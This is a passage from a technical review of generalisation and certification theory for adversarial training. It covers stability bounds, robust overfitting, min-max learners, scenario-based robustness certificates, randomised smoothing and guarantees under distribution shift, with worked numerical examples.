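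The formula does give a reason to stop early. Xiao and colleagues add a standard bound on how far training still is from the optimum, which falls like D²/(αT), where D is the initial distance from the best weights. The sum of the two bounds is smallest at

T\* = D / ( α · √(2GJr + 2G²/N) ).

When the term in r dominates, quadrupling the radius halves the best number of steps. Averaging the weights over the whole run halves the bound on the gap, which is consistent with the use of weight averaging as a remedy. If the loss is strongly convex with curvature at least m, the bound levels off at (2G/m)(Jr + G/N) as T grows.

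*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) extends the convex bound to several learners who train on separate data and exchange weights over a network. G/N becomes G divided by the total number of examples, and the term in r stays the same. So by this bound, the other learners' data reduces only the part of the gap that would exist without an adversary.

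### Do the bounds explain robust overfitting?

The bounds correctly predict the direction of two effects, those of the radius and the number of training steps. Xiao and colleagues trained networks at a fixed learning rate of 0.01 with radii from 2/255 to 10/255, and robust test accuracy declined faster at larger radii. The decline was roughly proportional to T at small radii and closer to √T at large ones, and they leave the reason for this difference as an open question. Hosseini and colleagues found in logistic regression that the gap grew with both the radius and the number of steps. It also depended on how well connected the learners were, which the bound does not include.

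These trends are weak evidence, because an upper bound can rise with T without the gap itself rising. Even if the gap does grow, test error can still fall if the training loss falls faster than the gap grows.

The bound for convex losses also mispredicts when the gap grows. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Rice and colleagues, 50,000 images in batches of 128 give 391 updates per epoch. Over 200 epochs, the step sizes add up to about 4,125, with 95% of that coming from the first 100 epochs, when the learning rate is 0.1. According to the bound, the permitted gap would therefore grow by only about 5% after the first drop in the learning rate. Yet the robust test error rose by eight points after that drop, during updates with a tenth or a hundredth of the original learning rate.

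For nonconvex losses, Xiao and colleagues prove a separate theorem, which requires step t to have size at most 1/(Ht). The term in r is then roughly proportional to T, although the step sizes add up to only about (ln T)/H. Xiao and colleagues consider the difference between the convex and nonconvex cases minor, but the CIFAR-10 experiment has T = 78,200 updates, for which ln T is only about 11. The learning rates in that experiment also fall much more slowly than the theorem requires.

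The size of the bound is another problem. The step sizes add up to 4,125, so the convex bound is below 1 only if G·J·r is less than 0.00012. In a deep network, the gradient for one layer's weights scales with the weights of the next layer, so no finite G or J holds for all possible weights. To get finite values, we would have to restrict the weights to a region and use the worst-case G and J there.

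The bound is loose even for logistic regression, where the theory fits best. Hosseini and colleagues used 100 examples with 200 features each, a typical example length of 20, and a step size of 0.03. With G = 20 and no adversary, the bound grows by 0.24 per step, so after three steps it exceeds 0.69, the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The theorem also requires a step size of at most about 0.01 for inputs of this length, so strictly speaking it does not cover the experiment.

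More data also helped. With 500,000 additional images, Rice and colleagues saw no severe robust overfitting. The robust test error fluctuated strongly from epoch to epoch but did not climb steadily. This doesn't contradict an upper bound, but the dominant term cannot explain it because that term does not depend on N. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* reviews empirical studies suggesting that networks memorise training images they cannot classify robustly, and that the loss rises steeply around the trained weights. Both effects depend on the particular images and weights, whereas G and J are worst cases over all images and weights.

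The derivation shows a step at which adversarial training is less stable than ordinary training. This has led to papers on alternatives, such as *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024).

### Moving both players at once

Adversarial training runs all ten steps of the attack against the current weights before it updates the weights. An alternative is to update the perturbation and the weights at the same time, with one gradient step each. *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) compares the stability of these two procedures.

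If the payoff is strongly convex for the minimising player and strongly concave for the opponent, both procedures have a gap of order 1/N, regardless of the number of steps. Without this curvature, simultaneous updates can diverge. For example, the payoff xy has its solution at x = y = 0, but each simultaneous step of size 0.1 multiplies the distance from it by √1.01, so the players spiral outwards. Any difference between two runs grows by the same factor at each step, reaching about 145 times its original size after 1,000 steps. Farnia and Ozdaglar show that the bound for simultaneous updates at a constant step size grows exponentially with T in convex–concave problems, and that this growth is unavoidable in a special case. The proximal point method, in which both players at every step solve a small min-max problem near their current position, keeps the gap under control in convex–concave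 problems.

For nonconvex problems, they conclude in favour of simultaneous updates, provided that both players learn at similar rates. Their experiments with generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces artificial data and a discriminator is trained to distinguish it from real data, support this.

This conclusion may not hold for adversarial training. Farnia and Ozdaglar compare upper bounds, and for nonconvex problems they assume that the opponent's payoff is strongly concave. The opponent then has a single best reply, which shifts smoothly as the weights change, so the jumps of size 2Jr do not occur. Xiao and colleagues object that the inner problem of adversarial training is not strongly concave in practice, and that a gap of order 1/N does not match the poor generalisation seen in experiments.

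### A small gap with a poor solution

So far, a small generalisation gap has been good news as long as the training loss is small too. In some min-max problems, however, the gap can be small or even negative although training has picked a clearly inferior solution. Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues (2022), in *What is a Good Metric to Study Generalization of Minimax Learners?*, show this for problems in which the opponent chooses one move y for all draws together. The quantity to minimise is then the primal risk,

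F(x) = max over y of E[ f(x, y, δ) ],

and training minimises F_N(x), the same maximum with the average over the sample in place of the expected value.

In their example, x lies between 0 and 1, y between −λN and λN for some large λ, and

f(x, y, δ) = x²/2 − x·( y²/(2N²) − δy + 1 ).

The draws δ are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√N, except that extreme values are cut off. On average δ contributes nothing, so the opponent's best move is y = 0. This gives F(x) = x²/2 − x, which has its minimum of −0.5 at x = 1.

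In a sample, the draws do not cancel exactly. Their sum Z is close to a standard normal variable, and the opponent can exploit it by playing y = NZ. The sampled problem becomes

F_N(x) = x²/2 − (1 − Z²/2)·x,

and its solution is x\* = 1 − Z²/2, or 0 if that is negative. When Z = 1, for example, training returns x\* = 0.5 and reports a value of −0.125. The true value of this choice is −0.375, which is better than reported but worse than the −0.5 that x = 1 would achieve. The minimising player has given up some of the available gain to protect itself against an opponent who was fitting noise.

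Since F_N(x) is never below F(x) in this example, the generalisation gap F(x\*) − F_N(x\*) is never positive. Averaged over Z, it is about −0.10, while the solution falls short of the optimum by about 0.135. Ozdaglar and colleagues state that this shortfall is at least 0.02. Their proof has a decimal-place error, but the direct calculation confirms the claim. The shortfall stays the same for every large N only because N appears in the payoff itself, so increasing the sample size also changes the problem.

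To detect such failures, Ozdaglar and colleagues define the primal gap of a choice x as F(x) minus the lowest possible value of F. The sample version is F_N(x) minus the lowest value of F_N. At x\* the sample gap is 0 by construction, but the true gap averages 0.135. Their bound on the difference between the two gaps contains a term proportional to C/√N, where C measures how far from zero the opponent's best reply to a sample can lie. In the example, C grows in proportion to N, so more data does not make this term small.

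The primal risk is enough to bound the expected loss of the chosen solution, and in the example the reported value is a valid, if pessimistic, bound. The primal gap shows whether a better choice was available.

Adversarial training does not have this problem. The adversary picks a separate perturbation for each input, so the maximum is inside the average. For any fixed weights, the training loss averaged over possible training sets therefore equals the expected robust loss. It follows that, on average, the lowest training loss is no higher than the lowest expected loss. If training reaches this minimum and the gap is small, the weights must be nearly as good as the best available. The link between stability and the gap also holds directly here. Farnia and Ozdaglar's preprint states this link for every min-max problem, but Ozdaglar and colleagues restate it with a condition: either the maximum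 can move inside the average, or the payoff is strongly concave for the opponent. The bound is larger in the strongly concave case.

When the opponent's move is shared, a slow opponent can improve the solution. If both players start at 0 in the example and move simultaneously with step size 1, the minimising player reaches the true optimum x = 1 after one step. If the opponent then replies with the best move for the sample, the next step takes x to 1 − Z²/2 (as long as that is positive). With simultaneous updates, the opponent needs on the order of N² steps to reach NZ. But x still ends at the same inferior value, so the advantage of simultaneous updates here is a form of early stopping.

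Ozdaglar and colleagues also trained generative adversarial networks on handwritten digits, once with simultaneous updates and once with ten discriminator steps for every generator step. Simultaneous training produced better-looking digits and a discriminator with much smaller weights, as their theory suggests, though they judged the digits by eye.

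## Can the same sample certify a solution against perturbed inputs?

As the threshold example showed, a bound on V does not limit adversarial risk, because an adversary only needs a draw that lies close to a failure. When inputs have thousands of coordinates, almost every draw may lie that close even if V is small.

### How close the failures are

Suppose that inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and that a classifier fails on 1% of them. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of all inputs then lie within a distance of 2.33σ of a failure, whatever shape the set of failures has. In general, an adversary who can move an input by a Euclidean distance r achieves

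adversarial risk ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(V) + r/σ ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function.

The inequality holds because, among all sets with a given probability, a half-space is the hardest to reach. For example, the inputs whose first coordinate exceeds 2.33σ form a half-space with probability 1%. An input in the middle of the distribution, where the first coordinate is 0, must move 2.33σ to reach it, whatever its other coordinates are.

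The distance of 2.33σ is the same in any dimension, but a typical input gets longer as the dimension grows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a Gaussian input with that many coordinates has a length of about σ√3072, or 55σ. A change of about 4% of that length is therefore enough to make half of all inputs fail, and about 8% is enough for 99%. Reducing V helps little. Certifying a V of one in a million takes roughly 10,000 times as many scenarios, but the median distance to a failure is still at most 4.75σ, about twice 2.33σ.

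Adversarial risk can be far higher than this lower limit. If the first coordinate is divided into intervals of length 0.1σ and the classifier fails on the first hundredth of each, V is still about 1%, but every input is within 0.05σ of a failure. So even for Gaussian inputs, a small V puts no upper limit on adversarial risk.

The inequality applies to copies of a single photograph with Gaussian noise added, though not to photographs themselves, which don't follow a Gaussian distribution. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) made 1,000 such copies of each test image and used an attack to search for the misclassified image nearest to each copy. For the five CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models they examined, the median distance was close to the largest value that the inequality allows. To keep misclassified images much further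 from the noisy copies, these networks would have had to make fewer errors in noise.

A clean image is a different case because it sits at the centre of the noise, far from typical noisy copies. Ford and colleagues had no theorem for this case, but they compared the measured distance from a clean image to the nearest error with the distance expected if the errors filled a half-space. If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors in 1% of copies, the half-space model predicts an error 0.23 away from the clean image, while a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away. Most images came close to this prediction. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated the most, with errors somewhat further away than predicted. One network for handwritten digits was a clear exception, since adversarial training had made it resist small perturbations without improving its accuracy in noise.

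Theorists have extended the inequality to other artificial distributions. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) covers data on a high-dimensional sphere, where an error set with a probability of 1% can reach almost to the equator. Trained networks again came near the theoretical optimum. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) covers data that a smooth generator produces from Gaussian random numbers. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) points out that all these arguments need a distribution that is concentrated within each class. The theorems do not establish whether real photographs meet this condition, which is an empirical question.

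### Counting the training cases that an adversary could break

The sample contains evidence about how many costs lie close to the failure threshold. Suppose the threshold is the largest of 500 observed costs, and an adversary can add up to 0.046 to a new cost. If the costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 24 of the 500 lie within 0.046 of the threshold, counting the largest one. If they are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, about 230 do. The adversarial risk is much higher in the second case, which the counts reflect but V does not. The only complication is that the same sample also determined the threshold, so the share of sampled costs this close to it may underestimate the adversarial risk.

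Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, turned this kind of count into a guarantee. Training solves

minimise c(x) + w · Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ℓ(x, δᵢ + a) ≤ ξᵢ for every scenario δᵢ and every a in Â.

Here c(x) is the part of the objective that depends only on x, such as the width of a prediction band, and x fails on a case if ℓ is positive. Training uses a finite set of perturbations Â because the full set A is usually infinite, and training on all of it would be much harder. The variable ξᵢ allows x to fail on a training case, with a penalty of w per unit. At the solution, ξᵢ equals the largest loss over Â, or 0 if that is negative, so this is adversarial training with an added term c(x).

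After training, one returns to the full set A. The adversarial complexity s is the number of training cases that meet at least one of these conditions:

- some perturbation in A makes x fail on the case;
- some perturbation in Â puts the case exactly on the boundary of failure, where ℓ = 0.

If Â also contains perturbations outside A, cases on which those cause a failure count as well. With confidence 1 − β, and for any distribution P that meets a mild condition described below,

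ε₁(s) ≤ adversarial risk ≤ ε₂(s).

To find the two bounds, set k = s and solve

C(N, k) t^(N−k) = (β/2N) · Σ from m = k to N − 1 of C(m, k) t^(m−k) + (β/6N) · Σ from m = N + 1 to 4N of C(m, k) t^(m−k)

for t. For k below N, the equation has two solutions. The upper bound ε₂ is 1 minus the smaller one, and the lower bound ε₁ is 1 minus the larger one, or 0 if that is negative. The first sum is the one from Garatti and Campi's theorem for consistent rules, with half of β. The other half goes to hypothetical samples of between N + 1 and 4N scenarios, which provide the lower bound. As N grows, both bounds approach s/N. In the example with 500 costs between 0 and 1, a count of 24 gives an interval from 1.6% to 11% for β = 10⁻⁴. The true adversarial risk is about 4.8%.

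### Why the count is enough

The proof has to work even though the training rule is not consistent. Suppose a new case satisfies the requirement for every perturbation in Â but violates it for some other perturbation in A. By the standard used for the assessment, x fails on this case, so a consistent rule would have to change x when the case is added to the sample. But training checks only the perturbations in Â, so it returns the same x.

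Campi and colleagues solve this by treating the solution as a pair, made up of x and a list of all the training cases on which x fails under A. If x fails on a new case but stays the same, the list grows, so the pair changes. A new case on which x does not fail changes neither x nor the list. The rule that returns the pair is therefore consistent even though the rule that returns x is not. The cases on the list and those on the boundary determine the pair, and these are exactly the cases that the adversarial complexity counts. The list does not affect whether x fails on a new draw, so the bound for the pair is a bound on the adversarial risk of x.

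For this to work, a case that stays strictly inside the allowed region under every perturbation in Â must not influence x. Convexity of c and ℓ in x guarantees this. Each case that touches the boundary must also influence x individually. To rule out degeneracy, the theorem assumes that, for any fixed x, a new draw puts a perturbed case exactly on the boundary with probability 0. In regression, this holds if the output has a density given the input. Classification is harder because labels take only a few values. Campi and colleagues expect an argument from their earlier work on the non-adversarial case to carry over, but they do not prove this in the paper.

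If Â contains perturbations outside A, the upper bound still holds but the lower bound does not, because some of the counted cases may be harmless under A. This version applies when someone has trained against strong perturbations and wants to know the ordinary risk.

### Prediction bands for synthetic data

Campi and colleagues illustrate the method with 500 noisy points scattered around a curve. They fit a curve with a band around it to these points, and the adversary may move each point within a disc whose radius varies with location but never exceeds 0.05. The table shows the results for β = 10⁻⁴. A lower w penalizes points outside the band less.

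| Points used in training | Penalty | Half-width of the band | Adversarial complexity | Certified adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original point only | high | 0.377 | 24 | 1.6% to 11% |
| Centre and four edge points of each disc | high | 0.426 | 7 | 0 to 5.5% |
| Same, with discs 1.5 times as large | high | 0.460 | 4 | at most 4.4% |
| Original point only | low | 0.200 | 67 | 7.2% to 22% |
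| Centre and four edge points of each disc | low | 0.247 | 32 | 2.5% to 13% |

The plain band in the top row contains all 500 points, but 24 of the discs stick out of it. Training on four extra points per disc widens the band by 13% and halves the upper bound. Seven discs still stick out slightly because four points do not cover a whole circle, and the certificate accounts for this. The band in the bottom row is a third narrower than that in the top row, but its upper bound is only two percentage points higher.

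However, the intervals for the plain and robust bands overlap, so they do not prove that the robust band has the lower adversarial risk. The confidence that all five certificates hold at once is also 99.95% instead of 99.99%, because their failure probabilities add up. The same rule applies when testing one band against several perturbation sets to see how the risk grows with the strength of the adversary.

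### Flight data and an improvised check

Campi and colleagues ran a test on real data from a remotely piloted model aircraft that NASA had flown into stalls. The task was to predict the lift coefficient from two angles that describe the aircraft's orientation relative to the airflow. They drew N = 1,350 training points at random from 12 flights and let the adversary move each point within an ellipsoid meant to represent the differences between flights. They trained the robust band on 15 points on the surface of each ellipsoid.

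The adversarial complexity fell from 108 for the plain band to 14 for the robust band, which is 18% wider. With β = 10⁻⁴, the certified adversarial risk is 4.8% to 12.0% for the plain band and 0.20% to 2.93% for the robust one. The 1,350 points are nearly independent draws from a distribution that describes only these 12 flights. The certificate covers other flights only through the ellipsoid, so its validity for them depends on the assumption that the ellipsoid is large enough.

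The certified range for the ordinary risk was 0.27% to 3.17%. Of 5,000 further points from the same flights, 1.36% fell outside the plain band.

The check of the adversarial risk is much weaker. Campi and colleagues took 5,000 points from four other flights, of which 1.92% fell outside the plain band and 0.34% outside the robust one. They wanted to group the points in fours, one from each flight, treat each group as four draws from the same adversarial set, and count a failure if any point in the group fell outside the band. They could not match the points this way, so they multiplied the two rates by four, which gives about 7.7% and 1.4%. Both lie within the certified ranges.

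Multiplying by four overstates the risk if several points in a group fail together, but it also understates the risk because an adversary can choose from infinitely many positions rather than four. Campi and colleagues say they hoped these errors would roughly cancel. But any factor between 2.5 and 6.25 would have put both estimates inside their ranges, so the agreement is not very informative.

The 5,000 further points from the original flights could test the certificate more directly. Adversarial risk is the probability that the ellipsoid around a new draw sticks out of the band, and these points are new draws. One could put an ellipsoid around each point and count how many ellipsoids stick out, using the same procedure as for the training points. One could then use the four other flights to test whether the ellipsoid is realistic, which no theorem can establish.

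### Checking every perturbation

Calculating the adversarial complexity means checking, for each training case, whether any perturbation in A causes a failure. For a straight band and a ball of radius r, the check is simple, because it only compares the point's distance to the nearest edge with r. If the band has a slope of 2, this distance is the vertical gap divided by √5. The same distances can be compared with any other r to get the count for that radius.

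Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, apply the theorem to regions meant to contain the state of a moving system at each point in time. Each scenario is a whole trajectory, and the solution fails if a perturbed trajectory leaves the region at any time. They assume convexity in the parameters, a unique solution and the same condition on boundary cases. If the regions are balls and A is a polytope (a shape with flat faces), checking the corners of A is enough, because a convex region that contains the corners contains everything between them.

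Curved bands can make the search for the nearest edge nonconvex. When exact methods fail, Campi and colleagues suggest checking a fine grid of perturbations, which they note is only approximate. This search can miss failures, which makes the upper bound too low and the solution look safer than it is. Suppose the adversary could break 67 of 500 training cases, but the search finds only 24. The correct upper bound is 22%, but the user would report 11%. The lower bound remains valid because undercounting failures can only reduce it. If a method instead flags every case it cannot prove safe, it may count too many failures, so only the upper bound is valid.

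The theorem doesn't cover training a whole neural network, because the loss is not convex in the weights. Campi and colleagues expect Garatti and Campi's nonconvex theory to extend the theorem to classifiers that minimise the number of training errors. But gradient descent does not reliably find that minimum, and the complexity of a network trained this way is too high for a useful bound.

One could still freeze a network trained on other data and fit only a last layer with a convex loss. The theorem still applies because it requires convexity only in the fitted parameters, not in the input. Checking A then becomes the difficult part, since each perturbation has to pass through the frozen network.

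### Accuracy under attack

For neural networks, researchers usually measure robustness on separate test images rather than on the training sample. They most often report accuracy under a standard attack, which can overstate robustness because the attack may miss harmful perturbations.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results for 186 adversarially trained networks, published up to 2024, from the public leaderboard RobustBench. Accuracy under attack is measured with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, the best network classifies 75.28% of test images correctly under attack and 93.6% without one. The 98 networks in this category average 53.44% under attack. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, the best result is 62.12% under attack and 78.80% without. As with the prediction bands, robustness has a drawback, since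 the best CIFAR-10 network is 5.9 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary classifier.

It is unknown how much a stronger attack would lower these figures, and earlier defences give reason for caution. In 2019, Ford and colleagues knew of hundreds of papers on defences but only one whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed. Attacks use gradients to find failures, and several defences had merely made those gradients vanish. These defences also did not improve performance in random noise, which takes little compute to test because no search is needed. AutoAttack is a much better standard than the attacks of that time, but it still gives only an upper estimate of robust accuracy.

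### Verified accuracy

A verifier counts an image only if it can prove that no allowed perturbation changes a correct label. The share of images it counts, called certified robust accuracy, is conservative because some images without a proof may also be safe.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) distinguishes three families of certification methods. Relaxation methods replace the network with a simpler one that has at least the same range of outputs. Lipschitz methods limit how fast the outputs can change, and randomised smoothing adds noise to the input. The last two currently give the best results for perturbations limited in Euclidean length.

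*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes the basic certificate of Lipschitz methods. If the winning label's lead over each rival changes by at most K times the distance the input moves, the label cannot change within a distance of lead/K. A tight K is hard to find. Multiplying the limits for the individual layers gives a valid K, but it may be far too large. Suppose one layer stretches the first coordinate by 10 and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true K is 1, but the product is 100, which makes the certified radius a hundred times too small.

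In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid most of this loss by training layers that preserve distances. They replace convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, with shifts of the image. They chose shifts after proving that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges can preserve all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with the sign reversed. This allowed them to train networks with one to two billion parameters and raise certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. The certificate involves no sampling, so it holds with certainty for the image it covers.

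### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify a network without any knowledge of its internal structure. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image u, classifies the copies and takes a vote.

Suppose that the network assigns the label c to a proportion p of all possible noisy copies of u. If an adversary moves u by a distance r, the noise moves with it and p can fall. Among all classifiers with the same p, the fall is greatest when the copies labelled c form a half-space, in which case the new proportion is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). It stays above one half, and c wins the vote, as long as

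r < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

For p = 99% this is 2.33σ, the same distance as in the isoperimetric example, where it was an upper limit on how far a typical noisy input is from a failure of the network. The vote cannot change within this distance of u, even though the network itself may fail on much closer inputs. *Position* (2025) gives a more general formula that uses a lower bound on the winner's proportion and an upper bound on the runner-up's.

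Nobody can compute p exactly, so it has to be estimated from n noisy copies of the image. If all n copies receive the label c, the formula for the single threshold applies, and p is at least β^(1/n) with confidence 1 − β. For n = 100,000 and β = 0.001, this bound is 0.99993 and the certified radius is 3.81σ, the largest that this many copies can certify at this confidence. The draws are independent by construction, but they only add noise to one image, so n does not measure how many images the classifier gets right.

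A statement about new images requires a separate set of test images. If the method certifies the correct label for a proportion q of 10,000 test images, the true robust accuracy of the vote is at least q minus 2.8 percentage points. Of these, 2.7 points account for the choice of images (by Hoeffding's inequality, at the confidence used earlier), and 0.1 points account for false certificates, when each certificate has β = 0.001. This bound applies to an ideal vote over all possible noise. In practice, the vote uses a finite number of noisy copies, and for an input near the edge of the certified radius, p may be barely above one half, so a small sample can give the wrong winner.

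*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) uses an image generator to remove most of the noise before classification. It reports approximate certified accuracies on ImageNet of 79% at radius 0, 74% at 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 56% at 1.5. These accuracies apply to very different perturbation sets from the similar figure of 62.12% under AutoAttack. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so changing each by 4/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 6.1. If all the values may change at once, a certificate with radius 1.5 covers changes of only about 1/255 per value.

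Comparisons on the same data are rarer. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that a smoothed classifier's measured robustness exceeded its certified accuracy in every test, in one case by 30 points, and attributes the gap to cautious confidence bounds from only 200 noisy copies. Weak attacks probably contributed too, because they were designed against a different model. The attacks also limited the change in each feature, whereas the certificates limited the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the measured figures left out cases that the classifier got wrong without an attack. We therefore cannot tell how much of the 30-point gap comes from failures that the attacks missed and how much from robust predictions that the method could not certify.

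## What does a certificate say when new draws come from another distribution?

In the previous section, an adversary could move an input, but the input was first drawn from P. Here, new cases come from another distribution P′, and V′ is the probability that the solution fails on a draw from P′. V′ can be 1 even if V is tiny, as the threshold example showed. If P′ is unrestricted, this can happen whenever the solution fails on even one case, because P′ may put all its mass on that case.

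### What unlabelled inputs can and cannot settle

People who want to use a classifier in a new setting can often collect inputs there long before anyone labels them. For example, a hospital may have thousands of its own scans with diagnoses, but only scans without diagnoses from a clinic it wants to serve. Researchers call this problem domain adaptation.

Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied three assumptions that might make domain adaptation solvable: the inputs have similar distributions under P and P′, some classifier in the learner's class does well under both, and a given input has the same label probabilities under both. Statisticians call the last assumption covariate shift. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift, even combined with one of the other two assumptions, does not guarantee success for any algorithm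 that sees no labels from P′. Covariate shift is popular because it seems sufficient on its own.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a failure of this kind, which can be shown with 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line. P is uniform over the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and P′ is uniform over the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. No point has two labels, so covariate shift holds. The learner may use any threshold classifier, which answers 0 below some value and 1 above it. Two such classifiers disagree only on an interval, and every interval has the same probability under P and P′ to within 0.001, so the two input distributions are practically identical for this class. But the classifier that is always right under P answers 0 everywhere, so it is wrong on every draw from P′.

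Some problems still require inputs from P′. Suppose three points on a line have the labels 1, 0 and 1, and P′ covers the middle point and one of its neighbours. A single threshold that can assign 1 to either side can label either pair correctly, but not all three points. The learner has to see inputs from P′ to find out which pair P′ covers, and according to the survey, no amount of labelled data from P can replace them.

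A natural way to use such inputs is to reweight the training examples, so that an example counts for more if its input is common under P′. Ben-David and colleagues show that this can greatly improve the result in one problem and make it much worse in another, even though the learner has the same data in both. For example, suppose that under P, 60% of the inputs are of type a, with the label 1, and 40% are of type b, with the label 0. Under P′, 10% are of type b and 90% are of a new type c. The classifier has to give the same answer for every input, and without reweighting it answers 1. Reweighting discards type a, which never occurs under P′, so the answer becomes 0. This change lowers V′ from 100% to 0 if type c has the label 0, but raises it from 10% to 90% if type c has the label 1.

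### Limits on how much probabilities can change

A guarantee for P′ therefore requires a limit on how much P′ differs from P. The simplest limit uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P′ assign to the same event. Failure is an event, so V′ exceeds V by at most this distance. If V ≤ 0.05 and the distance is 0.1, then V′ ≤ 0.15. A smaller limit on V′ would not hold in general, because the shift from P to P′ may move 10% of the probability from cases that pass to cases that fail.

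Another option is to limit the density ratio. If no event is more than four times as likely under P′ as under P, then failure is at most four times as likely, so V ≤ 0.05 gives V′ ≤ 0.20. This bound is the best possible, because every failing case may be exactly four times as common under P′. For the classifier that is right on every daytime photograph and wrong on every night photograph, raising the share of night photographs from 4% to 16% raises V from 0.04 to 0.16. The density ratio is 4 and the total variation distance is 0.12, so both rules give 0.16 (4 × 0.04 and 0.04 + 0.12).

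More data can make the bound on V′ arbitrarily small under a density ratio limit, but not under a total variation limit. With a density ratio of at most 4, certifying V ≤ 0.0125 also certifies V′ ≤ 0.05. For a single threshold and β = 10⁻⁶, this takes 1,099 scenarios instead of the 270 needed to certify V ≤ 0.05. With a total variation distance of 0.1, the bound on V′ stays above 0.1 for every N. The density ratio, however, has no finite limit if P′ includes a kind of case that never occurs under P. The confidence is the same under either limit, because the step from V to V′ is valid for every solution.

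For a classifier, the limit must also account for changes in labels. The bound in *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) includes one term for the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions and another for the average difference between the old and new labelling rules. If the distance is 0.06 and 4% of the old inputs would now get a different label, the two terms add up to 0.10. Unlabelled inputs from P′ can help estimate only the first term.

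Total variation distance does not measure how far cases move. In the example with 2,000 points, P and P′ share no points, so their distance is 1, the maximum, even though each point of P has a neighbour in P′. Many real changes, such as a slightly brighter lamp or a small sensor offset, alter every measurement a little and may also produce a distance of 1.

### Small moves across the boundary

The Wasserstein distance is small for such changes because it measures how far the probability mass has to move, but by itself it gives no bound on V′. Suppose that every cost under P is 0.999 and the solution fails when a cost exceeds 1, so V is 0. Adding 0.002 to every cost makes V′ equal to 1, although the Wasserstein distance is only 0.002. If the costs start closer to 1, an even smaller shift has the same effect. A bound also requires knowing how much probability lies just inside the boundary.

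One can assume a limit on it. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction Under General Distribution Shift*, do this for conformal prediction, a method that builds prediction intervals from a trained model's errors on a separate set of cases. A failure is a new error above the threshold that these cases supply. If the density of the errors is nowhere above b, and their distributions under P and P′ are at most a Wasserstein distance μ apart, then

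V′ ≤ V + √(2bμ).

Let K be the increase in V. At least this much probability has to cross the threshold. Since the density is at most b, this probability occupies a stretch of length K/b or more, so it has to move an average distance of at least K/(2b), even if it starts right next to the threshold. Probability times average distance is therefore at least K²/(2b), and it cannot exceed μ. For costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1, and μ = 0.001 can raise V from 0.05 to 0.095. An opponent who moves the costs nearest the threshold achieves exactly this increase. This argument requires a bound b on the density, an additional assumption about P that the scenario bounds do not need.

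### From adversarial risk to shifted draws

Campi and colleagues use the sample to assess how much probability lies near the boundary. Their 2025 paper on adversarial actions does this with the adversarial risk, even though the distribution-shift problem has no adversary.

Let P and P′ be at most a Wasserstein distance μ apart. We can then pair each draw δ from P with a draw δ′ from P′ so that the average distance within a pair is at most μ (or as close to μ as we like). If the solution fails on δ′, there are two possibilities. Either δ′ lies within a distance r of δ, in which case an adversary with radius r could have caused a failure by starting from δ. Or the two are more than r apart, and by Markov's inequality this happens in at most a fraction μ/r of the pairs, since otherwise the average distance would exceed μ. Adding the two probabilities gives

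V′ ≤ (adversarial risk at radius r) + μ/r.

The adversarial complexity s, the count of critical training cases from the previous section, bounds the first term. So with confidence 1 − β,

V′ ≤ ε₂(s) + μ/r.

This theorem still assumes convexity and the earlier theorem's condition on boundary cases, and the user may choose any distance between cases. The solution need not have been trained against perturbations, because r is used only to count the critical cases. Campi and colleagues contrast this with a 2022 theorem by Yan, Parise and Bitar, which applies only to solutions that satisfy the constraints under every perturbation of every training case, with a radius tied to μ. That theorem also does not adapt to the observed complexity.

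Markov's inequality makes the bound looser. With evenly spread costs, a threshold of 0.996 and μ = 0.001, the worst P′ gives V′ = 0.049, but the formula gives 0.067 at its best radius, about 0.032, even if we know the adversarial risk exactly. If all costs lie at the same distance below the threshold, this looseness disappears, because an opponent can then push at most a fraction μ/r of them across. In every case, though, keeping the second term below 5% requires r to be more than 20 times μ, so the solution has to withstand perturbations much larger than the average shift.

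A larger radius lowers μ/r but adds critical cases, and the best radius is hard to predict. The user can fix a list of h radii beforehand, try them all and keep the lowest bound. As with several perturbation sets, the failure probabilities add up, so the confidence falls to 1 − hβ. Dividing β by h restores the confidence to 1 − β. With h = 30, this raises the number of scenarios needed for a single threshold at β = 10⁻⁶ from 270 to 336.

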